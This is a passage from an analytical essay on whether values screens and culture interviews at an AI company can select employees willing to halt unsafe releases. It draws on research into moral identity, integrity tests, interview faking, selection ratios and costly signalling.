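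A correlation of 0.17 predicts behaviour slightly better than chance. If both measures follow a normal distribution, about 55 per cent of people with above-average moral identity will behave better than average, compared with 45 per cent of those with below-average moral identity. The results varied a lot between studies, so the correlation for any one kind of conduct could be well above or below 0.17.

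### When attitudes are a better guide

Attitudes should predict an act better when they are about that act. In the Amsterdam and Palermo experiments, broad traits such as conscientiousness did not predict who would defy the experimenter, but attitudes to authority did. This comparison only weakly supports the idea, because the Palermo experiment also had over three times as many people in the laboratory and so could detect weaker links. If it holds, employers would do better to ask about a specific act, such as delaying a release against a manager's wishes, than about ethics in general.

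Experience probably helps as well. Bocchiaro and colleagues accept that people may be able to predict what they would do in familiar situations, but not in complex and unfamiliar ones. An engineer who has halted a release before knows what the meeting was like and whether colleagues were angry afterwards, which a new graduate would have to guess.

The psychologist Icek Ajzen's theory of planned behaviour, which Oelrich used, gives a reason the guess might be wrong. In this theory, planned action depends on a person's attitude to the act, the pressure they feel from others and how easy they think the act will be. People fail to do what they intended when the act turns out harder than they thought. Someone may sincerely intend to object to a dangerous release, then discover that the decision is already made or that they don't know whom to tell.

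Attitudes also predict behaviour less well when people are under pressure to act against them. Hertz and Krettenauer cite a review of hundreds of studies, by Wallace and colleagues, in which attitudes predicted behaviour better when social and other pressures were weak. Money is another such pressure. Bostyn and colleagues describe an experiment by FeldmanHall and colleagues in which people were more willing to harm others for profit in a real situation than in an imagined one. Employees who have to choose between safety and a fortune in shares face a similar choice.

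The share-price question does well on the first of these conditions because it is about a specific event. It does badly on experience, since hardly any applicant has seen a safety decision wipe out their employer's value. On pressure, it tests only the response to money. In the version Mills reported, the company has already chosen safety, so the employee only has to accept the loss. An employee whose managers want to release an unsafe model would face pressure from both money and authority, which is closer to what the students in Amsterdam faced. An applicant could answer the share-price question honestly and well, live up to the answer, and still give in to a manager.

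None of these studies focused on scientists or engineers whose employer wants them to do risky research. Applying the results to an AI company means generalising from students who wrote misleading messages and from employees who suspected fraud. AI researchers may well be better at predicting their own behaviour, since many of them have thought about such choices for years. They also have much more money at stake than a student who took part for €7.

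### Many small acts and one costly one

People who think attitudes and character matter have a good reply to these weak correlations. A single act depends on many accidents, such as mood, time pressure and who else is in the room. Over many occasions the accidents tend to cancel out, and what is stable about the person becomes easier to see. Let r be the correlation between a score and a single act, and let c be the average correlation between one act and another by the same person. The correlation between the score and the average of k acts is then:

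correlation with the average = r·√k / √(1 + (k − 1)c)

If c is 0.2, the 0.17 correlation for observed moral behaviour rises to about 0.32 for the average of ten acts and about 0.37 for the average of 50. It can never exceed 0.38, however many acts are averaged. The gain depends on c, and 0.2 is only a guess. Averaging helps more when people are less consistent from one occasion to the next, because there is more chance variation to cancel out.

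Hertz and Krettenauer also suggest that moral identity predicts general tendencies better than conduct in a narrowly defined situation. Moral identity had a correlation of 0.25 with other people's reports of someone's behaviour, which usually cover many situations over a long time, and 0.17 with direct observation, which usually covers one situation. The difference between the types of measure was only marginally significant.

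This helps an employer who wants staff to follow test procedures every week or to report small faults. It doesn't help much with the event in the share-price question. An employee may face a choice like that once in a career, so k is 1 and the formula gives the original 0.17. The employer also can't assume that someone who usually acts well on small occasions will do so on the large one. Reporting a minor bug usually pleases the manager, while objecting to a launch may enrage the manager and cost everyone in the room a great deal of money. The Palermo students who refused the professor and then obeyed the experimenter weren't consistent even from one room visit to the next.

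Correlations somewhat understate how well rare acts can be predicted. If only 9.4 per cent of people report wrongdoing, as in Amsterdam, a normally distributed score that ranked every reporter above every non-reporter would have a correlation of only about 0.57 with reporting. A correlation of 0.17 is therefore a larger share of the maximum possible than it would be for a common act, but it still leaves most of the difference between people unexplained.

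Colleagues' behaviour may matter more at such a moment. In Palermo, two people objecting aloud raised refusal among unscreened students from 21 to 76 per cent. *The role of personality in whistleblowing* (Fischer and colleagues, 2024) lists several other circumstances in which people report more often. These include more serious wrongdoing, as well as financial rewards for reporting and an organisation that approves of it, both of which the employer controls.

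If an employer wants to judge character when hiring, the averaging argument is a reason to ask people who have worked with the applicant for years, because they have seen many small acts. Anthropic's recruiters reportedly do this already, and what they hear is probably better evidence of character than the applicant's prediction of how they would react if the shares became worthless.

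## How well do hiring tests predict conduct at work?

Some retailers give applicants questionnaires called integrity tests, which are meant to predict theft, rule-breaking and similar conduct. Researchers who study these tests follow people into real jobs, which was not possible in the experiments with students.

### How integrity tests work

According to Sackett's *Integrity Testing for Personnel Selection*, the lie-detector industry developed the first integrity tests in the 1960s and 1970s, mainly to predict theft. Some, known as overt tests, directly ask applicants how common they think theft is, how harshly they would punish it and sometimes whether they have stolen anything. An item might ask, "What percentage of employees take things from work without permission?" An applicant who answers 80 per cent would get a worse score than one who answers 5 per cent, on the theory that people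 who think stealing is common find it easier to excuse.

Personality-based tests measure traits such as dependability, hostility and thrill-seeking, but their purpose is hidden from applicants. For example, applicants might say whether they agree that "I sometimes do risky things just for fun". Employers use the scores to predict counterproductive work behaviour, which is deliberate conduct by staff that harms the organisation or its members, including theft, violence, drug use on the job and repeated absence.

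Sackett also describes conditional reasoning tests, which look like logic puzzles. One item states that American cars have become more reliable and asks why. Applicants can answer that carmakers used to know less about building reliable cars, or that they built bad cars on purpose to sell more spare parts. Choosing the second answer suggests that an applicant readily sees hostile motives in others, a tendency more common among people prone to harmful conduct at work.

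Anthropic's questions about moral quandaries and the share price are most like an overt integrity test, because applicants can see what the interviewer wants to know. But an integrity test has fixed questions and a fixed scoring key, so researchers can give it to thousands of people and compare their scores with their later behavior.

### The case that the tests work

The best-known evidence for integrity tests is *Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities* (1993), in which Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt pooled 665 correlations and estimated a validity of 0.41 for predicting supervisors' ratings of job performance. *Meta-Analysis of Integrity Tests* (1992), their longer report on the same project, explains where this estimate comes from.

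The 0.41 comes from only 23 of the 665 correlations, covering 6,674 people who took a test as applicants and whose supervisors later rated them. Using these was sensible, since employers want to know how a test works on applicants. Ones and colleagues then corrected the result for range restriction and for noise in the ratings, because two supervisors often disagree about the same employee. Undoing both corrections with the averages in their report gives an observed correlation of about 0.25.

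Performance ratings are a poor measure of ethics, since a charming employee who steals may still get good ones. For counterproductive work behaviour, the tests' average validity was 0.47, but it was 0.58 when people admitted to their own misconduct and 0.32 when researchers used outside measures such as company records. Among current employees who took an overt test and admitted to misconduct at about the same time, the corrected correlation was 0.99. If someone says that taking office supplies is harmless and also admits to having taken some, that is little evidence that the test predicts misconduct.

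The most useful figures for an employer come from studies that tested applicants and then used records of their later misconduct, not self-reports. In these studies, validity was 0.39 for overt tests and 0.29 for personality-based ones. For theft alone, the validity of overt tests was only 0.13, although they were designed to predict theft. Employers don't catch every thief, but Ones and colleagues calculated that correcting for even very unreliable theft records would raise the figure only to about 0.20. They suspected that overt tests measure general conscientiousness. The validity of overt tests was only 0.09 when researchers tested existing employees and waited for records of misconduct, and Ones and colleagues could not explain why it was so much lower than for applicants.

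About three-quarters of the 665 correlations came from service industries, especially shops. The tests predicted counterproductive behaviour better in highly complex jobs, with a validity of 0.68, than in simple ones, where it was 0.43. Ones and colleagues had thought the tests might work less well in complex jobs, because applicants may be better at disguising themselves and dishonesty may be harder to detect. But the figure for complex jobs is based on only 2,246 people, so it is weak evidence about AI researchers. There is firmer evidence that integrity scores are almost unrelated to mental ability, so clever applicants are about as likely as others to score well.

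### Why a later review found less

*The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests* (Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues, 2012) had stricter inclusion rules. It accepted only studies that met professional standards for checking tests and tried to predict individuals' behaviour at work from a scale specific to integrity, which left 104 studies.

| Outcome | Ones and colleagues | Van Iddekinge and colleagues |
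|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| Counterproductive work behaviour, all measures | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| Employees' own reports of it | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Outside measures of it | 0.32 | 0.15 (employee records), 0.11 (reports by others) |

In both reviews, validity falls by more than 0.25 when the evidence of misconduct comes from someone other than the employee, but the remaining validity differs between them. Ones and colleagues also corrected for range restriction, but this explains little of the difference between the reviews. When Van Iddekinge and colleagues tried such a correction, their figure for job performance rose from 0.15 to 0.18.

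Employee records can make a test look worse than it is. Suppose 20 per cent of staff steal and the employer catches a quarter of them at random. A test that correlates at 0.33 with actual theft would then correlate at about 0.15 with recorded theft. Van Iddekinge and colleagues corrected for unreliable measures, which may have partly fixed this problem. The true validity probably lies between 0.15 and the 0.42 for self-reports. An employer should lean towards the lower figure, since self-reports tend to make a test look better than it is.

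### The argument over which studies to count

Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt (2012), in *Integrity Tests Predict Counterproductive Work Behaviors and Job Performance Well*, replied that the new review used only part of the evidence and counted some scales that were not integrity tests. They also criticised it for not examining several features of the studies at once. This matters because, in their own data, studies that relied on people admitting misconduct usually asked about it at the same time as they gave the test, so it is hard to know whether the self-reports or the timing raised the correlation.

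The companies that sell the tests objected, in *Test Publishers' Perspective on "An Updated Meta-Analysis"* (Harris, Jones and colleagues, 2012), that the review left out laboratory experiments, comparisons of contrasting groups such as offenders and non-offenders, and studies that tracked whole workplaces over time. In a study of the last kind, a chain of shops might start testing applicants and find that it loses less stock. Such evidence is close to what an employer cares about, but the drop could have another cause, such as cameras installed in the same year. Ones and colleagues had themselves written in 1992 that such evidence was not convincing on its own.

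Van Iddekinge's team defended their choices in *The Critical Role of the Research Question, Inclusion Criteria, and Transparency* (2012). Only about 30 per cent of the studies they could obtain from the 1993 review met their standards. They also analysed some of the kinds of study they had excluded and found suspiciously high validities, up to 0.80 for studies involving lie detectors. An employer may learn from a lie-detector session what applicants admit under pressure, but not what they will do in the job.

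The two sides also disagreed about the publishers' influence. In the 2012 review, validity for job performance was 0.27 in studies by test publishers and 0.12 in studies by others. Ones and colleagues replied that this need not mean bias, since publishers might, for instance, study better tests or have better access to employers. In 1992, Ones and colleagues had found almost no difference between published and unpublished results, but that comparison leaves out any results that publishers never handed over. An AI company that checked its own culture interview would have much the same conflict of interest as a publisher checking its own test.

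In *On Reconciling Conflicting Meta-Analytic Findings Regarding Integrity Test Validity*, Sackett and Schmitt (2012) did not think the choice of studies explained the whole dispute. They concentrated on studies that tested applicants, followed them over time and did not rely on self-reports. The two reviews still differed on these studies, and Sackett and Schmitt judged that neither the exclusion rules nor the statistical corrections were a likely explanation. Neither review team had documented all its data in enough detail for anyone to find the cause.

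So a review's overall average depends heavily on its mix of studies, and including many self-reports will make the tests look good. But nobody has explained why the two teams got different results from the kind of study that matters most to an employer.

### New estimates for tests and interviews

Ten years later, Sackett and colleagues reopened the question for hiring methods in general, mainly by disputing the usual correction for range restriction. About 80 per cent of the studies in a typical review test existing employees, who were hired through another method, so the right correction is usually less than 10 per cent. In one influential review of interviews, the correction had raised the estimates by about 40 per cent.

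*Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compares its new estimates with those from a 1998 summary by Schmidt and Hunter. All the estimates are for overall job performance, not ethics or safety. In about one setting in ten, validity would be lower than the figure in the last column.

| Hiring method | 1998 estimate | New estimate | One setting in ten is below |
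|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Life-history questionnaire, scored from past results | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Integrity test | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| General conscientiousness test | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 |

The new figures may be slightly too low, because Sackett and colleagues made no correction where they lacked the information for one. The 0.31 figure for integrity tests is about twice what Van Iddekinge and colleagues found for job performance, so the old dispute remains unresolved.

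The gap between structured and unstructured interviews matters for AI companies. In a structured interview, every candidate gets the same questions and interviewers score the answers on a common scale. In an unstructured one, interviewers decide for themselves what to ask and how to judge the answers. Anthropic's partly scripted culture interview falls between the two. If its interviewers score answers by general impression, 0.19 is probably the better estimate, and in some workplaces unstructured interviews are no use at all. Anthropic could fix this fairly easily by asking everyone the same questions and agreeing beforehand what a good answer contains, though coaches could more easily sell a fixed script to candidates.

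*Personality test validity differs between low-stakes and high-stakes employment settings* (Loy, Christiansen and colleagues, 2025) compared situations in which people have more or less to gain from a good score. If validity differs between them, a company can't assume that questions tested on current staff will work equally well on applicants.

### A trustworthy employee may still be an unsafe one

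Counterproductive work behaviour overlaps only partly with unsafe behaviour, mostly in safety compliance. An operator who ignores rules or takes drugs at work is a much greater danger to a nuclear plant than one who is often ten minutes late. The outside measures that Ones and colleagues list, such as disciplinary actions and dismissals for theft, don't include whether an employee reported a hazard or objected to a dangerous decision.

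Some of these measures, such as a supervisor's rating of how disruptive an employee is, could count against people who object. A manager who wants to release a model on Friday may well rate an engineer who keeps bringing up a bad test result as disruptive. A hiring test that predicted this rating would tend to reject applicants like that engineer.

Some personality-based tests may have the same problem. According to Sackett, one widely studied test covers trouble with authority, and another covers social conformity. In the Palermo experiment, people who scored lower on authoritarianism were more likely to refuse the experimenter's request. Trouble with authority may mean fighting with teachers rather than objecting on principle, so the conflict may be small in practice. Still, an employer who wants staff to obey safety rules and defy a reckless manager may need a separate score for each.

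Employers can also test for a trait that closely matches the conduct they care about. Pletzer, Oostrom and colleagues, in *Comparing domain- and facet-level relations of the HEXACO personality model*, studied workplace deviance, another name for counterproductive work behaviour. In data on 2,570 people, one narrow trait, fairness (a tendency to avoid fraud and cheating), explained almost as much of the variation in deviance as six broad personality traits combined. Fairness is one part of honesty-humility, which did not predict defiance in the small Amsterdam experiment.

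Most of the deviance data in this research came from questionnaires, so the link with fairness may look stronger than it is. But the result supports the idea that attitudes predict an act best when they are about that act. Fairness is closely related to theft and fraud. For a safety screen, the equivalent might be a willingness to give a manager bad news, which an interviewer could ask about without discussing AI risk. An applicant's view of how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe is much less related to what they would do on a normal working day.

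This is consistent with the finding that situations matter. Sackett gives the example of taking $20 from a friend's wallet, a cash drawer, a cash machine, a salesclerk who hands over too much change, or a wallet lying in the street. The situation affects how many people take the money, but in each situation some people are more likely to take it than others. A hiring test can help with the differences between people, while the employer controls much of the situation. *Clusters of general counterproductive behavior and associated personality profiles* (2026) also treats personality as a substantial cause of counterproductive behaviour, both at work and elsewhere.

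### What would you do, and what did you do?

Sackett and colleagues recommend asking applicants to show or describe the behaviour a job requires, for example with questions that begin "tell me about a time when". They found that methods built around a particular job generally predict performance better than measures of general traits. But their figure of 0.42 for structured interviews combines questions about past conduct with hypothetical ones, so it doesn't show which kind predicts performance better.

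Their estimates for situational judgment tests are more informative about hypothetical questions. These tests describe a problem at work and offer several possible responses. Some ask applicants which response is best, and others ask what they would do. Both versions have a validity of 0.26 for job performance. What people say they would do therefore predicts performance somewhat, but on average no better than their knowledge of what they should do. One would expect this if many applicants answered both questions the same way.

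A test of this kind also has many items, and the share-price question is only one. Suppose a 20-item test has a reliability of 0.80 and a validity of 0.26. If its items are equally good, each one alone would have a validity of only about 0.12. An interviewer who puts a lot of weight on one memorable answer is relying on a much weaker predictor than the full test.

Questions about past conduct are poorly suited to new graduates, and Sackett and colleagues could not tell from existing research whether structured interviews work as well for inexperienced applicants as for experienced ones. An AI company might do better to give new graduates a realistic task, such as reviewing a safety report that contains a serious flaw, and see whether they point out the flaw when the interviewer seems keen to move on.

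### Using an applicant's record

Life-history questionnaires, which psychologists call biodata, are the most direct evidence in these estimates that facts about someone's past can predict their work. They ask about an applicant's experiences and past behaviour. Their validity is 0.38 when the employer gives points for answers that went with good performance among earlier staff, and 0.22 when psychologists decide which answers ought to matter. Years of experience alone have a validity of 0.07.

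The difference between 0.38 and 0.22 is a reason for caution in designing a safety screen. Employers often guess wrong about which facts matter, so even a plausible sign, such as having once resigned on principle, may not predict that an applicant will speak up again. An AI company would have to check its guesses against what its own staff later did, because scoring rules that predict performance in sales might not predict who will halt a model's release.

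Records from other people have an advantage over any questionnaire because applicants can't change them. Ones and colleagues found a few studies that compared personality-based tests with police reports, references from previous employers and assessments made during hiring. The corrected correlation was 0.77. They rightly did not treat this as a normal estimate of validity, since most of these sources describe what applicants did before they got the job. The correlation suggests that tests and references pick up some of the same things, but it doesn't show how well either predicts future conduct.

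In medicine and financial advice, regulators license people and keep disciplinary records that employers can check. AI research has no such system, so recruiters mostly rely on former colleagues. A clean record is also weaker evidence of good conduct if the applicant has had little opportunity to do harm. Employers need to read bad records carefully too, because an applicant who was warned for insubordination may have ignored a safety rule or refused to break one.

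## How far can a screen change a workforce when applicants know the wanted answer?

How far a screen changes a workforce depends on its validity, the base rate and the selection ratio. The effect is easiest to calculate if we first assume that all applicants answer honestly, then account for faking.

### The gain from an honest screen

Suppose that people's willingness to halt unsafe work under pressure varies along a scale, that this trait and the screen scores both follow a normal distribution, and that the company hires the applicants with the highest scores. Then:

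average gain in the trait = validity × average screen score of those hired

If the company hires the top 20 per cent of applicants by screen score, their average score will be 1.40 standard deviations above the average applicant's. Their average willingness to halt unsafe work will be 0.21 standard deviations above the average applicant's if the screen's validity is 0.15, and 0.59 if it is 0.42. Van Iddekinge and colleagues found a validity of 0.15 when they checked integrity tests against employee records, and 0.42 when they checked them against employees' own reports of misconduct.

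Suppose that 20 per cent of applicants would halt unsafe work, which is close to the 23.5 per cent of Amsterdam students who refused or reported. If an employer hires the 20 per cent of applicants who score highest on the screen, the share of hires who would halt unsafe work is 26 per cent at a validity of 0.15 and 39 per cent at 0.42. Even with the stronger screen, most hires would let unsafe work continue.

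Employers can use the Taylor-Russell tables to estimate what share of their hires will be satisfactory. Taylor and Russell (1939), in *The Relationship of Validity Coefficients to the Practical Effectiveness of Tests*, thought their colleagues were too pessimistic about weak tests. Under a common formula of the time, a test with a validity of 0.50 counted as only 13 per cent as good as perfect prediction. Taylor and Russell pointed out that if half of a company's applicants would be satisfactory and it hired the 30 per cent who scored highest on such a test, 74 per cent of its hires would be satisfactory.

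Their figures for a base rate of 20 per cent show how much depends on the selection ratio:

| Validity | Hires top 5% | Hires top 20% | Hires top 50% | Hires top 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 30% | 26% | 23% | 21% |
| 0.40 | 49% | 38% | 29% | 23% |
| 1.00 | 100% | 100% | 40% | 25% |

A culture interview that most candidates pass can do little to change a workforce, however accurate it is. If half pass and the validity is 0.15, the share who would halt unsafe work rises by only three percentage points. Screening also yields few such people if they are very rare among applicants. If 5 per cent of applicants would halt unsafe work, hiring the top 20 per cent raises their share to 7 per cent at a validity of 0.15 and to 12 per cent at 0.40.

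### One objector or one careless colleague

Whether six extra people in 100 make a difference depends on the task. Suppose ten people review an AI model before its release, and any one of them can stop the release by insisting on it. If each has a 20 per cent chance of being willing to insist, the chance that the team includes at least one such person is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 per cent. In other tasks, one careless person is enough to cause harm, for example by copying a secret model to an unprotected laptop. If 20 per cent of applicants are that careless, an unscreened team of ten has the same 89 per cent chance of including at least one.

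| Chance that a team of ten contains | No screen | Validity 0.15 | Validity 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one person who would object | 89% | 95% | 99% |
| At least one careless person | 89% | 79% | 47% |

The company hires the top 20 per cent in both screened cases. In the first task, the team would probably have an objector even without a screen, but the weaker screen more than halves the risk of having none, from 11 to 5 per cent. That reduction is valuable if the company makes many such decisions. In the second task, the team is still very likely to include someone careless after the weaker screen, and the company would do better to make the secret model impossible to copy.

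A weak screen does relatively more good when the people to avoid are rare. If 2 per cent of applicants are careless, an unscreened team has an 18 per cent chance of including one, and a screen with a validity of 0.15 reduces this to 11 per cent. That estimate depends heavily on assuming a normal distribution, which often describes extreme cases poorly.

These figures also assume that each team member acts independently, but people watch their colleagues. In *The voice bystander effect*, Hussain, Shu and colleagues (2019) argue that employees are less willing to raise a problem when they think others know about it too. They surveyed 132 employees and their managers at a large electronics company and ran experiments with 163 students and 440 working adults, according to Maryland Smith Research (2019). The effect remained after they accounted for whether people felt safe speaking up and expected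 it to make a difference. They expect it to be strongest where employees get on well with managers, since each can assume that someone else has mentioned the problem.

If knowing that nine colleagues have seen the same test result halves each person's chance of objecting, from 20 to 10 per cent, the chance of at least one objection falls from 89 to 65 per cent. The weaker screen would raise it to 75 per cent, still below the 89 per cent for an unscreened team without this bystander effect. Having a manager ask each person separately for a verdict would do more good than the screen if it removed the effect.

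Colleagues can also encourage each other to speak up. *Every voice has its bright and dark sides* reports an experiment and a study of daily experiences at work in which seeing a colleague speak up inspired observers to do the same. In the Palermo experiment, two people objecting aloud had a very large effect. Objections and silence therefore both tend to cluster. Suppose the mood in the room gives everyone on the team a 35 per cent chance of objecting on half of all occasions and a 5 per cent chance on the other half. Each person's average is still 20 per cent, but the chance of at least one objection falls to 69 per cent. A screen could help if it found people who would speak first, but it might only find people who join in.

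### What a values screen costs in skill

A company that rejects applicants for their values has fewer skilled people to choose from. Suppose 1,000 people apply for 100 jobs, and their skill is unrelated to their values. If the company hires on a skill test alone, its hires score on average 1.75 standard deviations above the average applicant. If a culture interview first rejects half of the applicants, the hires' average falls to 1.40, and if it rejects four-fifths, to 0.80.

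The real loss is smaller because the skill test is imperfect too. If the skill test's validity for job performance is 0.40 and the culture interview's validity is 0.15, rejecting half of the applicants at the interview lowers average performance by about 0.14 standard deviations and raises willingness to halt unsafe work by 0.12. Rejecting four-fifths lowers performance by about 0.38 and raises willingness by 0.21. So as the interview rejects more applicants, each further gain in willingness comes with a larger loss in performance.

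Popular companies lose less skill by screening strictly for values. With 10,000 applicants for the same 100 jobs, rejecting half of the applicants reduces the average skill score of those hired only from 2.67 to 2.42. But popularity also gives applicants more reason to fake their answers.

Hiring can also make skill and good values seem opposed among staff even if they are unrelated among applicants. This happens when an employer adds the two scores and hires the people with the highest totals. An applicant with a poor score on one can then get in only with a very good score on the other. *A cautionary note on the effects of range restriction on predictor intercorrelations* (Sackett, Lievens and colleagues, 2007) reports a simulation in which two unrelated scores had a correlation of −0.47 among those hired when the employer took the top half by total score. If the employer takes only the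 top 20 per cent, the expected correlation is about −0.64. An illustration with 1,000 simulated applicants in *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* shows −0.71.

Selecting among real applicants can also weaken the correlation between two scores. Sackett and colleagues studied 1,787 students who had passed the entrance tests for Belgian medical and dental schools. Among these students, scores for reasoning ability and scientific knowledge had a correlation of only 0.13. After correcting for how the schools had selected the students, the researchers estimated a correlation of 0.46 among all applicants.

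The distortion is much weaker if the employer applies separate cut-offs, because a high score on one test can't make up for a low score on the other. Anthropic's culture interview reportedly works as a veto, which is closer to a separate cut-off. But if interviewers accept weak answers about safety from brilliant engineers, managers may later notice that their best engineers care less about safety. These exceptions would have created the pattern, but managers may wrongly conclude that concern for safety goes with low ability, and might then relax the screen.

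### How common is faking in interviews?

Levashina and Campion's *Measuring Faking in the Employment Interview* (2007) reports six studies in which they developed a questionnaire about faking and gave it to students who were looking for jobs. More than 90 per cent admitted to some faking, and between 28 and 75 per cent admitted to particular kinds closer to lying, such as inventing experiences or borrowing other people's.

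One of the studies surveyed 85 students within 24 hours of a real job interview, and 95 per cent admitted to opinion conforming in it, which includes pretending to share the interviewer's views. This is the kind of faking a culture interview most invites. But that figure apparently includes anyone who did it even "to a little extent". The average answer for opinion conforming was about halfway between "a little" and "a moderate extent", so many of these students may have just nodded at something they half agreed with.

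Inventing or borrowing experiences seemed to help applicants. Levashina and Campion estimated that a student who did none of this in a first-round interview had a 31 per cent chance of another interview or an offer, compared with 77 per cent for one who did it a little. The researchers warned that other influences might change these estimates, and the sample was small. Flattering and agreeing with the interviewer made no detectable difference. Nobody knows whether that would hold in an interview about values, where agreement is much closer to what the interviewer is scoring.

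Levashina and Campion also tested whether the type of question affects faking. They gave 151 students practice interviews for a course grade, with either hypothetical questions or questions about past conduct. Some interviewers asked follow-ups such as "Why?" and "Could you please elaborate?", and others didn't. Students reported more faking with hypothetical questions, as the researchers expected, and, unexpectedly, when interviewers asked follow-ups. Total faking averaged 1.41 on a five-point scale for questions about past conduct without follow-ups and 1.98 for hypothetical questions with follow-ups. Some students explained afterwards that they took a follow-up as a hint about what the interviewer cared about.

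This evidence counts against discussing the share-price question at length, because it is a hypothetical question with follow-ups. It also weakens the assumption that probing exposes prepared stories. However, the students got standard prompts, while a skilled interviewer could ask for details that a former colleague could confirm, such as who attended a meeting. Students who faked more under questioning also may not have done it convincingly.

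*Thou Shalt not Lie!* reports three experiments on ways to discourage faking in interviews. None of the methods worked, and warnings made some applicants react badly. The article says interviewers can hardly detect faking, and it cites an experiment by Weiss and Feldman in which 81 per cent of people told at least one lie in a 15-minute interview.

Levashina and Campion argue in *A Model of Faking Likelihood in the Employment Interview* that faking depends on an applicant's ability, willingness and opportunity to fake. Applicants to a well-known AI company have plenty of all three, because the company publishes its views, the jobs pay well and nobody can check an answer to a hypothetical question.

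### How much do applicants raise their scores?

Personality questionnaires give a better idea of how much applicants exaggerate. *A Meta-analytic Investigation of Applicant Faking on Personality Measures* (Birkeland, Manson and colleagues, 2006) combined 33 studies that compared job applicants with non-applicants. Applicants scored 0.45 standard deviations higher on conscientiousness and 0.44 higher on emotional stability, but only 0.13 higher on openness and 0.11 higher on extraversion. The pattern differed for certain jobs, such as sales, which suggests that applicants exaggerate the traits they think the employer wants. Applicants to an AI company would presumably exaggerate their concern about AI risk.

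Applicants might differ from other people for reasons other than faking, so some studies compare the same people when they are applying for a job and when they are not. *Faking by actual applicants on personality tests* combined 20 such studies and found that people describe themselves more favourably when applying. Griffith, Chmielowski and Yoshita (2007), in *Do applicants fake?*, estimated that 30 to 50 per cent of applicants had raised their scores, and found that this changed how applicants ranked.

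If every applicant raised their score by 0.45 standard deviations, the ranking would stay the same and the screen would be just as useful to an employer that hired from the top. But an employer with a fixed pass mark would reject fewer applicants. A mark that 20 per cent of honest applicants reached would let through about 35 per cent of applicants who raised their scores this way.

Faking does more damage when some applicants do it more than others. Suppose 30 per cent of applicants add one standard deviation to their scores but are otherwise like the rest, who answer honestly. If the company hires the top 20 per cent, fakers would fill 62 per cent of the places. The average honest score of those hired would fall only from 1.40 to 1.24 standard deviations above the applicant average, because most of the successful fakers would have had fairly good scores anyway. The company would therefore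 keep almost nine-tenths of the gain from an honest screen. A shop screening for punctuality could accept that result, but an AI company that relies on its staff to report test results truthfully may not want six in ten of them to have exaggerated to get hired.

### What coaching adds

Overt integrity tests seem easy to coach people for. *The Susceptibility of Overt and Covert Integrity Tests to Coaching and Faking* reports an experiment in which some participants received simple rules for answering and advice on avoiding high scores on the scales meant to catch fakers. It found strong evidence that people can be coached for the overt test. A culture interview has no fixed scoring key, so a coach has less to teach, but coaches who work at the company know what a successful answer sounds like.

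Advice also spreads without paid coaches. *Retesting After Initial Failure, Coaching Rumors, and Warnings Against Faking* examined 32,311 applicants for management jobs at an American retailer. Over several years, applicants who already worked for the retailer became more likely to choose only the most extreme answers on its personality test, while outside applicants did not. A rumour among staff about how to pass probably explains the difference. Employees who failed and retook the test scored substantially higher and gave more extreme answers. Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after 12 months, so some of its candidates also know which questions to expect.

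But commercial coaching may be less effective than people had thought, and preparation provided by the organisation itself may be more effective. Stemig, Sackett and Lievens reached this conclusion in *Effects of Organizationally Endorsed Coaching on Performance and Validity*, a study of a situational judgment test for admission to medical school. This supports Anthropic's decision to let applicants practise with Claude. If everyone prepares equally well, those who paid thousands of dollars for coaching have less of an advantage, and differences in scores better reflect differences between the applicants themselves.

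### Does faking lower validity?

Researchers disagree about whether faking makes hiring tests worse at predicting conduct. Those who think it does little harm can cite the studies of real applicants that Ones and colleagues collected. These applicants had an incentive to fake, yet their integrity scores still predicted supervisors' ratings and, less strongly, records of misconduct. Those correlations already reflect any harm from faking, so an employer shouldn't lower them again to account for it.

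That argument applies only to tests that researchers checked on real applicants, and only to the amount of faking at the time. A shop assistant taking an integrity test twenty years ago had less reason to prepare than an engineer applying for a job that might pay millions.

Faking changes how applicants rank, but the new ranking isn't always worse. Griffith and colleagues acknowledged that they couldn't show that faking reduced validity without measuring job performance. Some applicants fake well because they are good at working out what other people want, which may also make them better at their jobs.

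In *Tell me sweet little lies*, Buehl, Melchers and colleagues (2018) tested how faking affects how well interviews predict job performance, which few researchers had done before. They found that the effect depends on the kind of performance the employer is trying to predict. Interviews predicted contextual performance, which includes helping colleagues and doing useful things outside one's formal duties, better when people answered honestly.

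Contextual performance is close to safety participation, since both include voluntary acts such as pointing out a problem that is someone else's responsibility. So faking may do the most harm to the predictions an AI company cares about most. Skill at telling interviewers what they want to hear could even count against an applicant, who may later tell a manager that a model is safe because the manager wants to hear it.

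### Answers that cost something

Economists have a general explanation for why some statements are informative and others aren't. Michael Spence developed it in the 1970s to explain how employers could learn from applicants' education even if the education taught them nothing useful. Suppose an employer can't tell sincere applicants from insincere ones and offers the job to anyone who sends a certain signal. The signal separates the two types only if both of these are true:

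- it costs insincere applicants more than the job is worth to them;
- it costs sincere applicants less than the job is worth to them.

The job's worth is how much better it is than the applicant's next best option. Insincere applicants also send the signal if the first condition fails, and nobody sends it if the second does.

Applicants who falsely say they would accept losing their shares face little drawback beyond some discomfort about lying. Suppose 20 per cent of candidates would accept the loss and say so, and 90 per cent of the others say the same. Only 22 per cent of those who give the wanted answer would then mean it, while everyone who gave the other answer would have told the truth. The wanted answer would be more informative if more people disliked lying. If only half of the others lied, 33 per cent of those who gave it would mean it.

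The threat of being caught does little to deter lying by applicants who expect to be rejected for an honest answer, since the worst outcome of lying is usually the same rejection. To deter them, an employer would have to treat exposed liars worse than honest applicants, for example by barring only the liars from applying again. It would also need a way to detect the lies, which is hard when the question is about a hypothetical event.

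Accepting lower pay is a costlier signal of commitment than giving the wanted answer. If a safety-minded company offers $330,000 a year to engineers who could earn $400,000 elsewhere, someone who would give up $100,000 a year to work on its mission accepts, and someone who doesn't care about the mission declines. But if the company's shares are likely to add $200,000 a year, both accept. An AI company whose shares have made its staff rich can't use a modest salary as a signal, because applicants also consider the shares and the later value of having the company on their CV.

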